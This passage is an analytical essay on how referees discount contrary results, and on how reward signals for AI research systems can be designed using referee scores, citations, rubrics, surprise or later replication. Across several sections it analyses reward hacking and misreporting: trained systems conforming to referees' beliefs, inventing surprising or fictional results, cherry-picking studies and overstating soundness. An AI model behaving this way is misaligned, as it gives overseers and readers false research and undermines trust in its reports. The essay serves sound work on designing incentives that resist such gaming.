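Readers can filter evidence too, by ignoring results that don't fit with the rest of what they believe. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin tested when this helps. They simulated agents learning how often four related events occur: cloudy weather, rain, a sprinkler running and wet grass. The agents knew which events depended on which, but not the probabilities. They received 100 observations in each of 50 rounds. Some agents used all the evidence, while others rejected any update that made their beliefs less coherent.

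One of the measures of coherence was simple:

coherence = probability that all the statements are true together ÷ product of their separate probabilities

If "it is raining" and "the grass is wet" each have a probability of 50%, and the probability of both is 40%, their coherence is 0.40 ÷ (0.50 × 0.50) = 1.6. Unrelated statements score 1. Trpin and Justin tried two other measures and got very similar results.

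The filter helped when the evidence contained a lot of random error and the agents began with nearly correct beliefs. With 30% of the observed values corrupted, the filtering agents finished much closer to the true probabilities. With only 5% corrupted, the filter barely helped even well-informed agents, and it held back those who began with poor beliefs. When some of the evidence came from a source with a consistent slant, the filter never helped noticeably and usually did harm. Sometimes the filtering agents accepted the slanted evidence and rejected the reliable evidence.

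This fits the earlier finding that the value of a discount depends on the accuracy of the prior, but it also depends on the kind of error in the evidence. Trpin and Justin give publication bias as an example of a consistent slant. Filtering by belief is therefore a poor strategy for readers of a literature that referees have already filtered, because those readers will ignore the few contrary papers that the referees let through.

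Discounting results that contradict accepted beliefs can keep errors out of a literature, but it can also delay the correction of existing ones, and physics has examples of both. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled from the CERN laboratory to Italy faster than light. Physicists suspected a mistake because the result contradicted relativity, and investigators traced it to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was slightly wrong because he had used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Later researchers often got more accurate values, but scientists played these down because they differed from Millikan's, and the error took decades to correct.

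Physicists could doubt the OPERA result without keeping it from anyone. Because the team had announced the measurement, people who disbelieved it could also investigate it. A filter on publication would have made that investigation less likely without changing their disbelief.

### Stubborn researchers and stubborn gatekeepers

Bias may also help a field by stopping it from abandoning a good idea too soon. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) present a version of their 2024 model. A group of agents has to learn which of two slot-machine arms pays more often. One pays 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every agent chooses the arm it currently thinks is better, pulls it 1,000 times and shares the results. The group fails if misleading results lead everyone to prefer the worse arm, because nobody then tests the better one.

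Agents with confirmation bias sometimes ignore other agents' results. The chance that an agent accepts a set of results is

chance of accepting = λ^*t*

where λ is how probable the results seem given the agent's present beliefs, and *t* is the strength of the bias. If *t* is 0, agents accept everything. If λ is 0.1, an agent accepts the results 56% of the time when *t* is 0.25 and 32% of the time when it is 0.5. Agents always accept their own results.

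Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulated groups at each setting, up to a *t* of 0.75. The stronger the bias, the more often groups agreed on the better arm. Agents who preferred it were slower to give it up after a run of bad luck, so the group went on testing both. But while every unbiased group reached agreement within 10,000 rounds, some of the most biased groups had not done so after 30,000.

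Philosophers had already suggested that some dogmatism helps science by provoking argument. Gabriel and O'Connor cite Popper, among others, for this view, though Mahoney used Popper's logic to criticise his referees. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, also found a benefit to groups, in a model whose agents learn from each other's choices and rewards. Peters argues from psychological research that pursuing a predetermined conclusion can make a group's inquiry more reliable even when it harms the individual's thinking.

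But the agents in Gabriel and O'Connor's model are researchers, not referees, so when one ignores a result, the others can still accept it. If ten agents each have a 32% chance of accepting a surprising result, there is a 98% chance that at least one will, but that falls to 32% if a single referee with the same bias decides for all ten. Rejection also discourages people still testing the unpopular idea, and the benefit of bias in the model comes from their persistence.

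Even among researchers, the bias helps only if it is incomplete. When Gabriel and O'Connor made agents reject every result that seemed sufficiently improbable, some groups split permanently, with each side ignoring the evidence that might have changed its mind. The referees in the example of the 100 studies follow a similarly absolute rule. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether real groups behave like their simulated ones. A funder could also keep two rival ideas alive by paying for work on both, without anyone ignoring evidence.

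Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* proposes that advocates be allowed their biases, because each will develop the best case for one side, but that the people who run the discussion or decide its outcome be open-minded. It lists editors among the people who decide. Referees are harder to classify, since they often work on one side of the dispute they are judging. An editor can treat such a referee as an advocate and ask for specific objections that someone else can check.

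### Publishing the results that change minds

If studies are published to improve decisions, journals may have reason to favour contrary results. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, asked which results a journal should print if publishing any paper has a drawback, such as taking attention from other papers. In their model, a journal and its readers share a prior about some quantity, such as the benefit of a training programme. The journal sees a study's estimate and decides whether to publish it, and the readers then choose a policy. A result there is not worth publishing if it would leave the policy unchanged, and the most valuable results are those that change beliefs, and therefore decisions, the most.

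When readers choose along a scale, such as a tax rate, and bigger mistakes cost disproportionately more, the journal should publish if

distance of the estimate from the prior mean ≥ (1 + *S*² ÷ σ²) × √*c*

Here *S* is the study's standard error, which measures its imprecision, σ is the standard deviation of the prior, and *c* is the cost of publishing. If σ is 1 and √*c* is 0.5, a study with a standard error of 1 needs an estimate at least 1 away from what readers expected, and a study with a standard error of 2 needs one at least 2.5 away.

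For a yes-or-no policy, if readers would not adopt a programme without new evidence, the journal should publish only results good enough to persuade them to adopt it, however surprising the other results are. In an extended version of the model, where more evidence will arrive later, a precise null result can be worth publishing even if it changes nothing now, because it makes readers less likely to be misled by a noisy later study.

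In the worked example, this reasoning reverses the referees' verdicts. Suppose a paper is worth printing if it changes readers' confidence in the belief by at least ten percentage points. The contrary paper lowers that confidence by 20 points, and the agreeing paper raises it by only six. The journal should therefore publish the contrary paper, which has a 37% chance of being sound, and reject the agreeing one, which has an 80% chance. A referee who asks only whether a paper is probably sound ignores how much readers could learn from it.

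Favouring surprises also distorts the record. Frankel and Kasy prove that if publication depends at all on the estimate, the usual statistical guarantees fail for published papers. For example, if the true effect is zero and a journal prints only statistically significant results, none of the 95% confidence intervals it prints will contain the truth. The guarantees hold only if the journal ignores the estimate and selects by precision. Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, describes the same conflict between valid inference and usefulness to decision-makers. One reform he considers is having different outlets serve different purposes.

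But a preference for surprising results partly corrects itself. Once a contrary paper has lowered readers' confidence in a belief from 0.90 to 0.70, an agreeing paper would raise it to 0.87, so the journal should publish that paper too. The journal will still stop printing agreeing papers whenever confidence gets high, which leaves readers less sure of a true belief than they should be. A preference for agreement instead reinforces itself, and can make readers nearly certain of a false belief.

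Nissen and colleagues found no advantage in publishing selectively, because their model assumes that printing and reading a paper take no money or time. Frankel and Kasy agree that a journal should publish everything under those conditions. Frankel defended selection to the American Economic Association only for cases where someone has to decide what readers focus on.

Frankel and Kasy's main model also assumes that the journal knows how reliable each study is. In the model, the estimate is right on average, the standard error measures all its imprecision, and the result is no evidence of whether the researchers made a mistake. Frankel and Kasy note that one could enlarge the standard error to allow for design flaws, and they consider, as an extension, that a finding may be evidence about the quality of its own study. That possibility is the main difficulty for a referee judging a result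 that contradicts what the referee believes.

The table shows how much difference it can make. Readers expect an effect of zero, with a prior standard deviation of 1, and a sound study has a standard error of 1. In the last column, the study has a 30% chance of being broken, in which case its estimate is unrelated to the true effect and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10.

| Study's estimate | Readers' new estimate if the study is certainly sound | Readers' new estimate if it may be broken |
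|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

If the study is certainly sound, a more extreme result always changes readers' beliefs more. If the study may be broken, the change grows until the estimate reaches about 3 and then shrinks, because an estimate of 6 almost certainly comes from a broken study. A journal that required beliefs to change by at least 0.5 would publish the estimates of 2 and 3, but not 1, 4 or 6.

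Doubt about soundness therefore weakens the case for publishing the most extreme results, but not moderately surprising ones. How extreme a result must be before this doubt matters depends on how often studies of that kind go wrong and what their results look like when they do. Referees can estimate both from the method. The calculation also leaves out what people can learn by investigating a flawed study, as they did with the OPERA experiment.

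## What a reward signal for research should encode

A referee's doubt about a study normally affects one paper, which the authors have already written. If a developer trains an AI system on referees' scores, the same doubt also affects which papers the system writes next.

The developer first collects papers with the scores referees gave them and trains a *reward model* to predict those scores. A second model then writes new papers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the second model more likely to produce the kinds of paper that scored well. If the original referees marked down contrary results, an accurate reward model will do so too, whether or not the referees had good reasons, because it is trained only to predict their scores.

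### Reward models built from reviews, citations and rubrics

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an early version of the whole loop. They trained their reward model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of about 4,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The research model wrote three papers from each of 4,152 reading lists, and training pushed it towards the one CycleReviewer scored highest and away from the lowest-scoring one. Weng and colleagues stated openly that they had the research model make up its experimental results to speed up training, so the reward could depend only on how a paper read.

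CycleReviewer gave the system's papers an average of 5.36 out of 10, compared with 5.24 for preprints by human researchers and 5.69 for papers accepted at conferences. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers at a time and kept the one with the highest score, the average rose to 7.02, above that of the accepted papers. But three human experts who read papers selected this way gave them an average of 4.8, well below the 6.4 that ICLR's own reviewers had given accepted papers. The comparison with ICLR's scores is rough because the readers and papers differed.

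On papers written by people, CycleReviewer's scores differed from those of the other reviewers by 0.92 points on average, compared with 1.16 for an individual human reviewer. But a reward model that is accurate on ordinary papers can still be badly wrong about papers selected for the high scores it gave them.

Newer projects have tried to train the judgement itself more carefully. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing model trained on 4,011 ICLR submissions with their reviews and ratings. To produce examples of good reviewing, its developers had another model reconstruct steps that would lead to the review a human had written. If the human referee had disliked a result and then looked for reasons, this method could make the verdict appear to follow from careful reasoning. *PaperCritic* (2026) describes a model whose reward depends on the individual points in a review, including whether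 they are sound and substantive and how much they cover. This reward is closer than a single score to what an editor can check. But the model also developed recurring styles of review during training, and the soundness of its points varied with the style.

Other developers, such as Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, have used citations instead of referees' judgments. They built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and trained a model to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time. They then used it to train a second model to propose research ideas, rewarding each idea according to how many rival ideas it beat in the first model's comparisons. Citations reflect a whole community's reaction over years, so one hostile referee matters less. But people also cite false claims,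 and a model that reads only titles and abstracts cannot tell whether the method was sound.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), from Meta, describes a system trained to write research plans. Its developers automatically extracted research goals, and criteria for grading each one, from published papers. A frozen copy of the original model used these criteria to grade new plans. The grader can't mark a plan down for an unwelcome result, because nobody has carried out the plan. However, the criteria come from papers that already reported their results.

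A developer could test whether a reward model has learned the agreement effect by repeating Mahoney's experiment on it. The model would score pairs of papers with the same method but opposite results, on many questions where the prevailing belief is known. This would be much cheaper than recruiting referees, and the developer could do it before training anything with the model.

### How the discount changes what gets written

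Suppose a developer sets the reward for each paper to the probability that a rational referee would give to its being sound. In the worked example, the referee gives the belief a prior of 0.9, so a contrary paper receives 0.37 and an agreeing paper receives 0.80. A system that always reports agreement will receive 0.80 every time, while one that honestly reports what it finds will receive only 0.37 whenever its findings contradict the belief.

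| What the system does | Average reward if the belief is true | Average reward if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Always reports agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gain from always agreeing | 0.08 | 0.31 |

If the belief is false, 71% of honest papers contradict it, so honesty gets an average reward of 0.71 × 0.37 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 0.49. If the belief is true, only 18.5% of honest papers contradict it. The pressure to conform is therefore almost four times as strong when the referee is wrong, which is when an honest report would be most useful. Agreeing gets a higher reward whether or not the belief is true, so the system can learn to agree without determining which is the case.

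The referee in this example has acted rationally. Averaged over the referee's own uncertainty, honest papers score 0.70, the same probability of soundness that the referee assigned beforehand. The estimates of 0.37 and 0.80 are correct when authors report what they find. But once authors learn to report results that agree with the referee's belief to get the higher score, agreement is no longer evidence of a sound study. The referee would have to revise the estimates as the authors' behaviour changed, and a reward model trained on old reviews won't do that by itself.

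A system could increase this reward by choosing which study to submit, even if every paper accurately describes a study it carried out. Suppose the belief is false, and the system runs up to three studies and submits the first one that agrees with the belief, or a contrary one if none does. It will earn 0.65 on average, or 0.79 if it runs up to ten studies.

The reward can also discourage careful work when the referee's belief is false. A sound study contradicts a false belief 80% of the time, while an unsound one does so only half the time. If the flaws don't show in the report, honest papers from sound studies will receive an average reward of 0.46, compared with 0.59 for honest papers from unsound studies. When the belief is true, sound studies receive the higher reward, 0.78 compared with 0.59. A developer who rewards apparent soundness will therefore encourage careful research on questions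 where referees are right, but careless research where they are wrong.

Human authors also want to publish, so they face a weaker version of this incentive. But they care about other things, such as being right and not getting caught, and each writes only a few papers a year. A training process may compare thousands of papers by reward alone.

### Six things a developer could reward

The table shows what a contrary paper and an agreeing paper would earn under six standards. The first row uses the average recommendations from Mahoney's experiment, on his scale from 0 to 6, and the next four use the worked example. The units differ between rows, so only the comparison within each row matters.

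| What the developer rewards | Contrary paper | Agreeing paper |
|---|---|---|
| The referee's overall score | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| The method, scored before the result is known | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The probability that the paper's conclusion is true | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| The likelihood ratio for the conclusion | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| The change in the referee's belief | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| A forecast of a later replication or proof | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the outcome |

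The best argument for the overall score is that it can include things nobody thought to put on a checklist. An experienced referee may notice that a paper is confused, or that a technique seldom works outside the laboratory that invented it. There are also many thousands of past scores to learn from. But a single score mixes soundness, truth and suitability for publication, so a system can make up for weakness in one by improving another, and writing persuasively is usually easier than running a better study. CycleResearcher's papers, for example, scored well although their results were fictional.

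Rewarding the probability that the conclusion is true removes some of this confusion. A doctor or an engineer who has to act on a paper today needs this number, and it uses everything the referee already knows. But it is a worse reward than the soundness score. If the referee's belief is false, a system earns 0.49 by reporting honestly and 0.96 by always agreeing with the referee. A system can also do well by avoiding open questions, since a claim with a prior of 0.999 earns 0.999 before anyone has studied it.

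A comparison of discovery systems suggests what a preference for safe claims produces. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) asked several systems to make discoveries from 40 datasets. One system, OpenEvolve, repeatedly revised its analyses to improve a language model's score for valid output, claims that matched the analysis, and non-triviality. Its claims had the best evidential support of any system, at 4.78 out of 5, but the least value as discoveries, at 1.44. A fifth of them described only the availability or format of the data, and about two-thirds of the rest were simple associations or summaries. The non-triviality requirement was evidently easier to satisfy than its designers intended.

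### Scoring the method before the result exists

A referee who does not know the result cannot discount it. In results-blind review, the referee judges the question and the method, and the decision to publish stands whatever the study finds. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began an early form of this in the 1970s by accepting papers based on their plans, before the researchers had collected any data.

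The policy suited a field in which believers and sceptics could each find fault with any result. *Study preregistration* reports that these early papers contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. It also examines a later register of plans, which began in 2012. Sceptics would expect this drop if researchers had been trying several analyses and reporting the best one. But authors were not randomly assigned to submit plans, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways or studied different questions.

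A major advantage of results-blind scoring as a reward signal is that the system gains nothing by changing its result in either direction. In the worked example, it earns 0.70 whether it reports honestly or always agrees with the referee's belief, and whether or not that belief is true.

The drawback is that the score ignores what the result reveals about soundness. A results-blind referee would have had no reason to mark down the OPERA experiment's plan, even though its result, that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, led physicists to the loose cable. The Brier score, which is lower for more accurate estimates, measures how much information is lost this way. The table compares a results-blind referee, who always gives a study a 70% chance of being sound, with one who changes the estimate to 37% or 80% after seeing the result.

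| Referee | Error if the belief is true | Error if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Results-blind | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sees the result | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Seeing the result makes a referee's estimate of soundness more accurate if the referee's belief is right, and much less accurate if it is wrong. Referees who see the result do as well overall as referees who don't if about 72% of beliefs held with 90% confidence are true. The replication markets had close to that accuracy, so a defender of discounting can't assume that seeing the result would improve a typical referee's estimates. It clearly would for a belief as well tested as relativity.

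A system can exploit a results-blind score by describing elaborate precautions it won't take, or by planning a study too large for anyone to carry out. Training a system only on plans doesn't reward it for doing the research. The developer could hold back part of the reward until the system has carried out the plan and reported the result, but someone would then have to compare the report with the original records, because a description alone can hide a fraud like Soal's.

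### Paying for evidence or for surprise

A reward based on the likelihood ratio does not depend on the referee's prior, so a believer and a sceptic who agree about how studies go wrong should give the same paper the same reward. It also favours better research, since a study that is more likely to be sound, or has lower error rates, can move opinion further.

But a system can raise the ratio by making the study look better than it was. If it persuades the referee that a contrary study had a 99% chance of being sound instead of 70%, the ratio rises from 3.8 to 14.6. The reward also increases with the amount of evidence, even when the question is trivial, and a system can invent evidence of any strength. An invented version of Mrs Stewart's 37,000 card guesses would have received a very large reward.

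The change in the referee's belief measures how much a paper teaches that referee. The usual formula is

change in belief = *q* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability the referee gives the belief before reading the paper and *q* the probability afterwards. The result is in *nats*, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A contrary paper that lowers the belief from 0.90 to 0.70 scores about 0.15 nats, and an agreeing paper that raises it to 0.96 scores about 0.03. This reverses the agreement effect, and has the same appeal as Frankel and Kasy's argument for publishing the results that change decisions.

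*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used this measure, called *Bayesian surprise*, to decide which hypotheses a system should test. The system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset and asks a language model many times whether it is true. The share of "true" answers gives a prior. The system then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, shows the model the result, and asks again. It counts a surprise only when the model's average belief crosses 50%, and it spends more effort on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises. Under this rule, the contrary paper in the worked example would get no reward, because the referee still thinks the belief is probably true.

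With 500 hypotheses to test on each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with advanced scientific training were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses it counted as surprising. When the search instead used the model's direct rating of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, they were surprised by 11% to 21%. Agarwal and colleagues used surprise to steer a search, and did not train the model to produce it. The tests also ran on real data, and annotators who checked 175 of them judged about 98% to be valid and faithfully carried out.

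A system trained on surprise, and free to write whatever it liked, would have a strong reason to invent it.

| What the system does | Average change in belief if the belief is true | Average change in belief if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Always reports a contrary result | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A system rewarded for soundness has the most reason to misreport when the referee is wrong. Rewarding surprise instead moves the strongest incentive to cases where the referee is right, which are nine times as common if the referee's 0.9 confidence is accurate.

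Even an honest system can produce false surprises by testing enough unlikely ideas. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) gives the point at which most significant findings in a field are false:

share of tested hypotheses that are true < false positive rate ÷ (power + false positive rate)

Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. With a false positive rate of 5% and power of 80%, a positive result is more likely to be true than false only if more than 1 in 17 of the hypotheses tested (about 5.9%) are true. With power of 35%, the threshold rises to 12.5%. If a system searching for surprises tests hypotheses of which only 1% are true, then at 80% power it will find about six false effects for every real one, without any misconduct.

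A system could also test well-supported claims with studies too weak to confirm them. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the model expected to hold but the data did not support. Some of these may show that a common belief is wrong. But a small or noisy dataset can also fail to support a true belief, and a reward for surprise gives the system no reason to prefer a better test.

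The system can also count the same surprise more than once. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that AutoDiscovery judged every hypothesis against the model's original beliefs, even after earlier tests had given it reason to change them. When they showed the model the most relevant earlier findings before asking for its prior, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Experts in each field judged that earlier findings would have been informative for 29.5% of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 25% of 32 in social science, though these are small samples.

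In the worked example, a referee who never updates would give a reward of 0.15 nats for every contrary paper. A referee who does update would give 0.15 for the first, 0.22 for the second as the belief weakens, then 0.14, 0.05, and very little after that. But when Agarwal and colleagues changed the reward to follow updated beliefs, their search found no more genuinely new surprises than before. They also had to change how the system chose hypotheses, filtering out those that earlier findings already bore on and favouring those unlike anything tested so far. This raised the total by about 31%.

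In Chen and colleagues' comparison, AutoDiscovery's claims had weaker evidential support than those of a plain coding agent, scoring 3.70 compared with 4.22. Of AutoDiscovery's claims, 9.3% were both well supported and valuable, compared with 12.3% of the plain agent's. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival system and used a language model as the judge, although two human experts gave broadly similar scores. AutoDiscovery's claims were better supported than the plain agent's on one of the three groups of tasks. The comparison suggests that searching for surprise does not reliably produce well-supported claims, but it is not strong evidence that surprise makes them worse.

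A developer could remove the reason to invent surprises by basing the reward on how much a study should change the referee's belief on average, calculated before anyone knows the result. For the study in the worked example, this is about 0.06 nats. This reward would favor plans that are likely to teach the referee something but, like results-blind scoring, it would have the weakness of rewarding a plan as much as a completed study.

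### Waiting to find out

The remaining standard is whether the claim holds up. The system gives a probability that the claim is true, and the developer rewards it by scoring that probability against the result of a later replication or proof. The reward should use a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

The Brier score is an example. Suppose the system really thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being true but reports *q*. Its expected penalty is

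*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what the system reports, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A reward for being on the right side of 50% lacks this property, because a system that thought a claim 60% likely would lose nothing by reporting 99%.

A logarithmic rule is also proper, and it can pay the system for knowing more than the referee:

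reward = ln(system's probability for what turned out to be true ÷ referee's prior for it)

Suppose the system accepts all the figures in the worked example and finds a contrary result. It reports a 70% chance that the belief is true, where the referee had said 90%. The system gains 1.10 if the belief is false and loses 0.25 if it is true. By the system's own estimate, its average reward is 0.15, which equals the Bayesian surprise. But if the system had invented the result and had no real evidence, it should still have given the belief a 90% chance, and it would lose 0.12 on average by reporting 70%. Waiting for the outcome before giving the reward therefore still rewards real surprises on average, while penalizing invented ones.

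It also removes the reason to conform. A system that always reported agreement and gave the belief a 96% chance would gain 0.07 when the belief was true and lose 0.97 when it was false. If nine in ten such beliefs are true, it would lose 0.04 on average, while an honest system would gain 0.06. The developer needs to include enough questions on which referees are wrong, because a system trained only on true beliefs would score higher by always agreeing.

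These rewards arrive late, and most claims are never replicated. A developer who can repeat only some of the studies should choose them at random, so that the system can't be careful only with the ones it expects to be repeated. A system that is allowed to choose its own questions can still earn easy rewards by finding claims the referee is obviously wrong about, however unimportant they are.

A replication that copies a flaw in the original may also succeed for the wrong reason. If two laboratories both let the receiver in a ganzfeld experiment overhear the sender, a system would be right to forecast that the second will confirm the first. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of whatever result the developer uses to settle the question, even when that result is wrong.

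In mathematics, a developer can often avoid this problem by requiring a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step. A referee who finds a theorem incredible can run the checker, after which the referee's prior belief should matter almost not at all. But the computer checks only the formal statement, so a system could prove something weaker than its paper claims. It could also produce endless correct theorems that nobody needs. If a formally proved theorem seems impossible, the referee should suspect the translation into formal language, because that is the one step the computer has not checked.

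### Checking more instead of scoring lower

Both sides might accept a compromise in which the referee's prior determines how thoroughly someone checks a paper but does not affect its score. The referee's suspicion of a contrary study is useful because it shows where faults are more likely, but the paper would lose reward only if someone found one.

Kennedy (2004), a parapsychologist who had moved to pharmaceutical research, proposed something similar for controversial claims. Before a drug company begins a decisive trial, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan, including the number of patients and the main statistical test. Afterwards, inspectors often visit to compare the records with the reported data. Kennedy wanted a committee of parapsychologists, moderate sceptics and a statistician to approve plans for important psi experiments in the same way, and perhaps to inspect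 some of the sites.

He reported that workers in drug research generally don't resent the checking, and that it finds a surprising number of mistakes. But everyone's work gets checked, so nobody has to take a check as an accusation. A rule that applied only to results someone disbelieved would be harder to accept.

Kennedy also expected that the more extreme sceptics would never agree in advance that a plan was good enough. The compromise can therefore be tested by asking a referee who wants extra checks to say beforehand which ones would be sufficient. The referee should then accept the result if it passes them. A referee who cannot name any is using the demand for more checks to reject the paper.

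The compromise works only if the right people pay for the quality control. Drug companies pay for much of their own because an approved drug can be very profitable. Most researchers with an unpopular finding can expect no such reward. Kennedy calculated that a ganzfeld experiment needs 192 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 33%. Researchers would have to fund those trials before they knew whether anyone would believe them.

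If checks are deducted from an AI system's reward, the original problem returns. Suppose each check reduces the reward by a fixed amount, and only papers that contradict the referee's belief need one. An honest system will lose reward for 71 checks in every 100 papers if the belief is false, but for only 18 or 19 if it is true, so honesty again reduces its reward most when the referee is wrong. The developer should pay for the checks instead, since the developer wants the information and chose whose prior to use.

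Even if a check itself takes nothing off the reward, checking only contrary papers creates an incentive to agree. Suppose a paper earns 1, or 0 if a check finds a fault. Checks find 60% of faults, including altered results, and never report a fault that isn't there. An honest system loses some reward when checks find faults in its contrary papers, while a system that changes every contrary result to an agreeing one is never checked. The developer can correct this by also checking one in five agreeing papers, chosen at random, and deducting five times as much for any fault found in them.

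| Papers the developer checks | Honest, belief true | Always agrees, belief true | Honest, belief false | Always agrees, belief false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary papers only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| All contrary papers and one in five agreeing papers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

With the random checks, honest reporting earns more reward in both cases, and its advantage is by far the largest when the belief is false. The developer has to run about 35 checks per 100 honest papers if the belief is true and 77 if it is false, instead of checking all 100. Using the referee's prior therefore saves some money without giving the system a reason to report what the referee expects. But if checks cannot detect altered results, the larger deduction will not stop a system from altering them.

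The compromise also gives some bad papers the full reward, because by the referee's own estimate, a contrary study that passes a check of this quality still has a 41% chance of being unsound. Readers can still apply that estimate when they decide what to believe, though defenders of discounting could say that leaving it out of the reward wastes information. Including it would change which results reach readers.

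Checking can become a lot of work if a system submits many extraordinary claims. The developer could require the system to deposit some of its reward with each claim, set the amount by how much work the check will take, and return it unless the check finds a fault. An honest and careful system would seldom lose its deposit, however surprising its results, but a system that kept making up discoveries would soon have no reward left to deposit.
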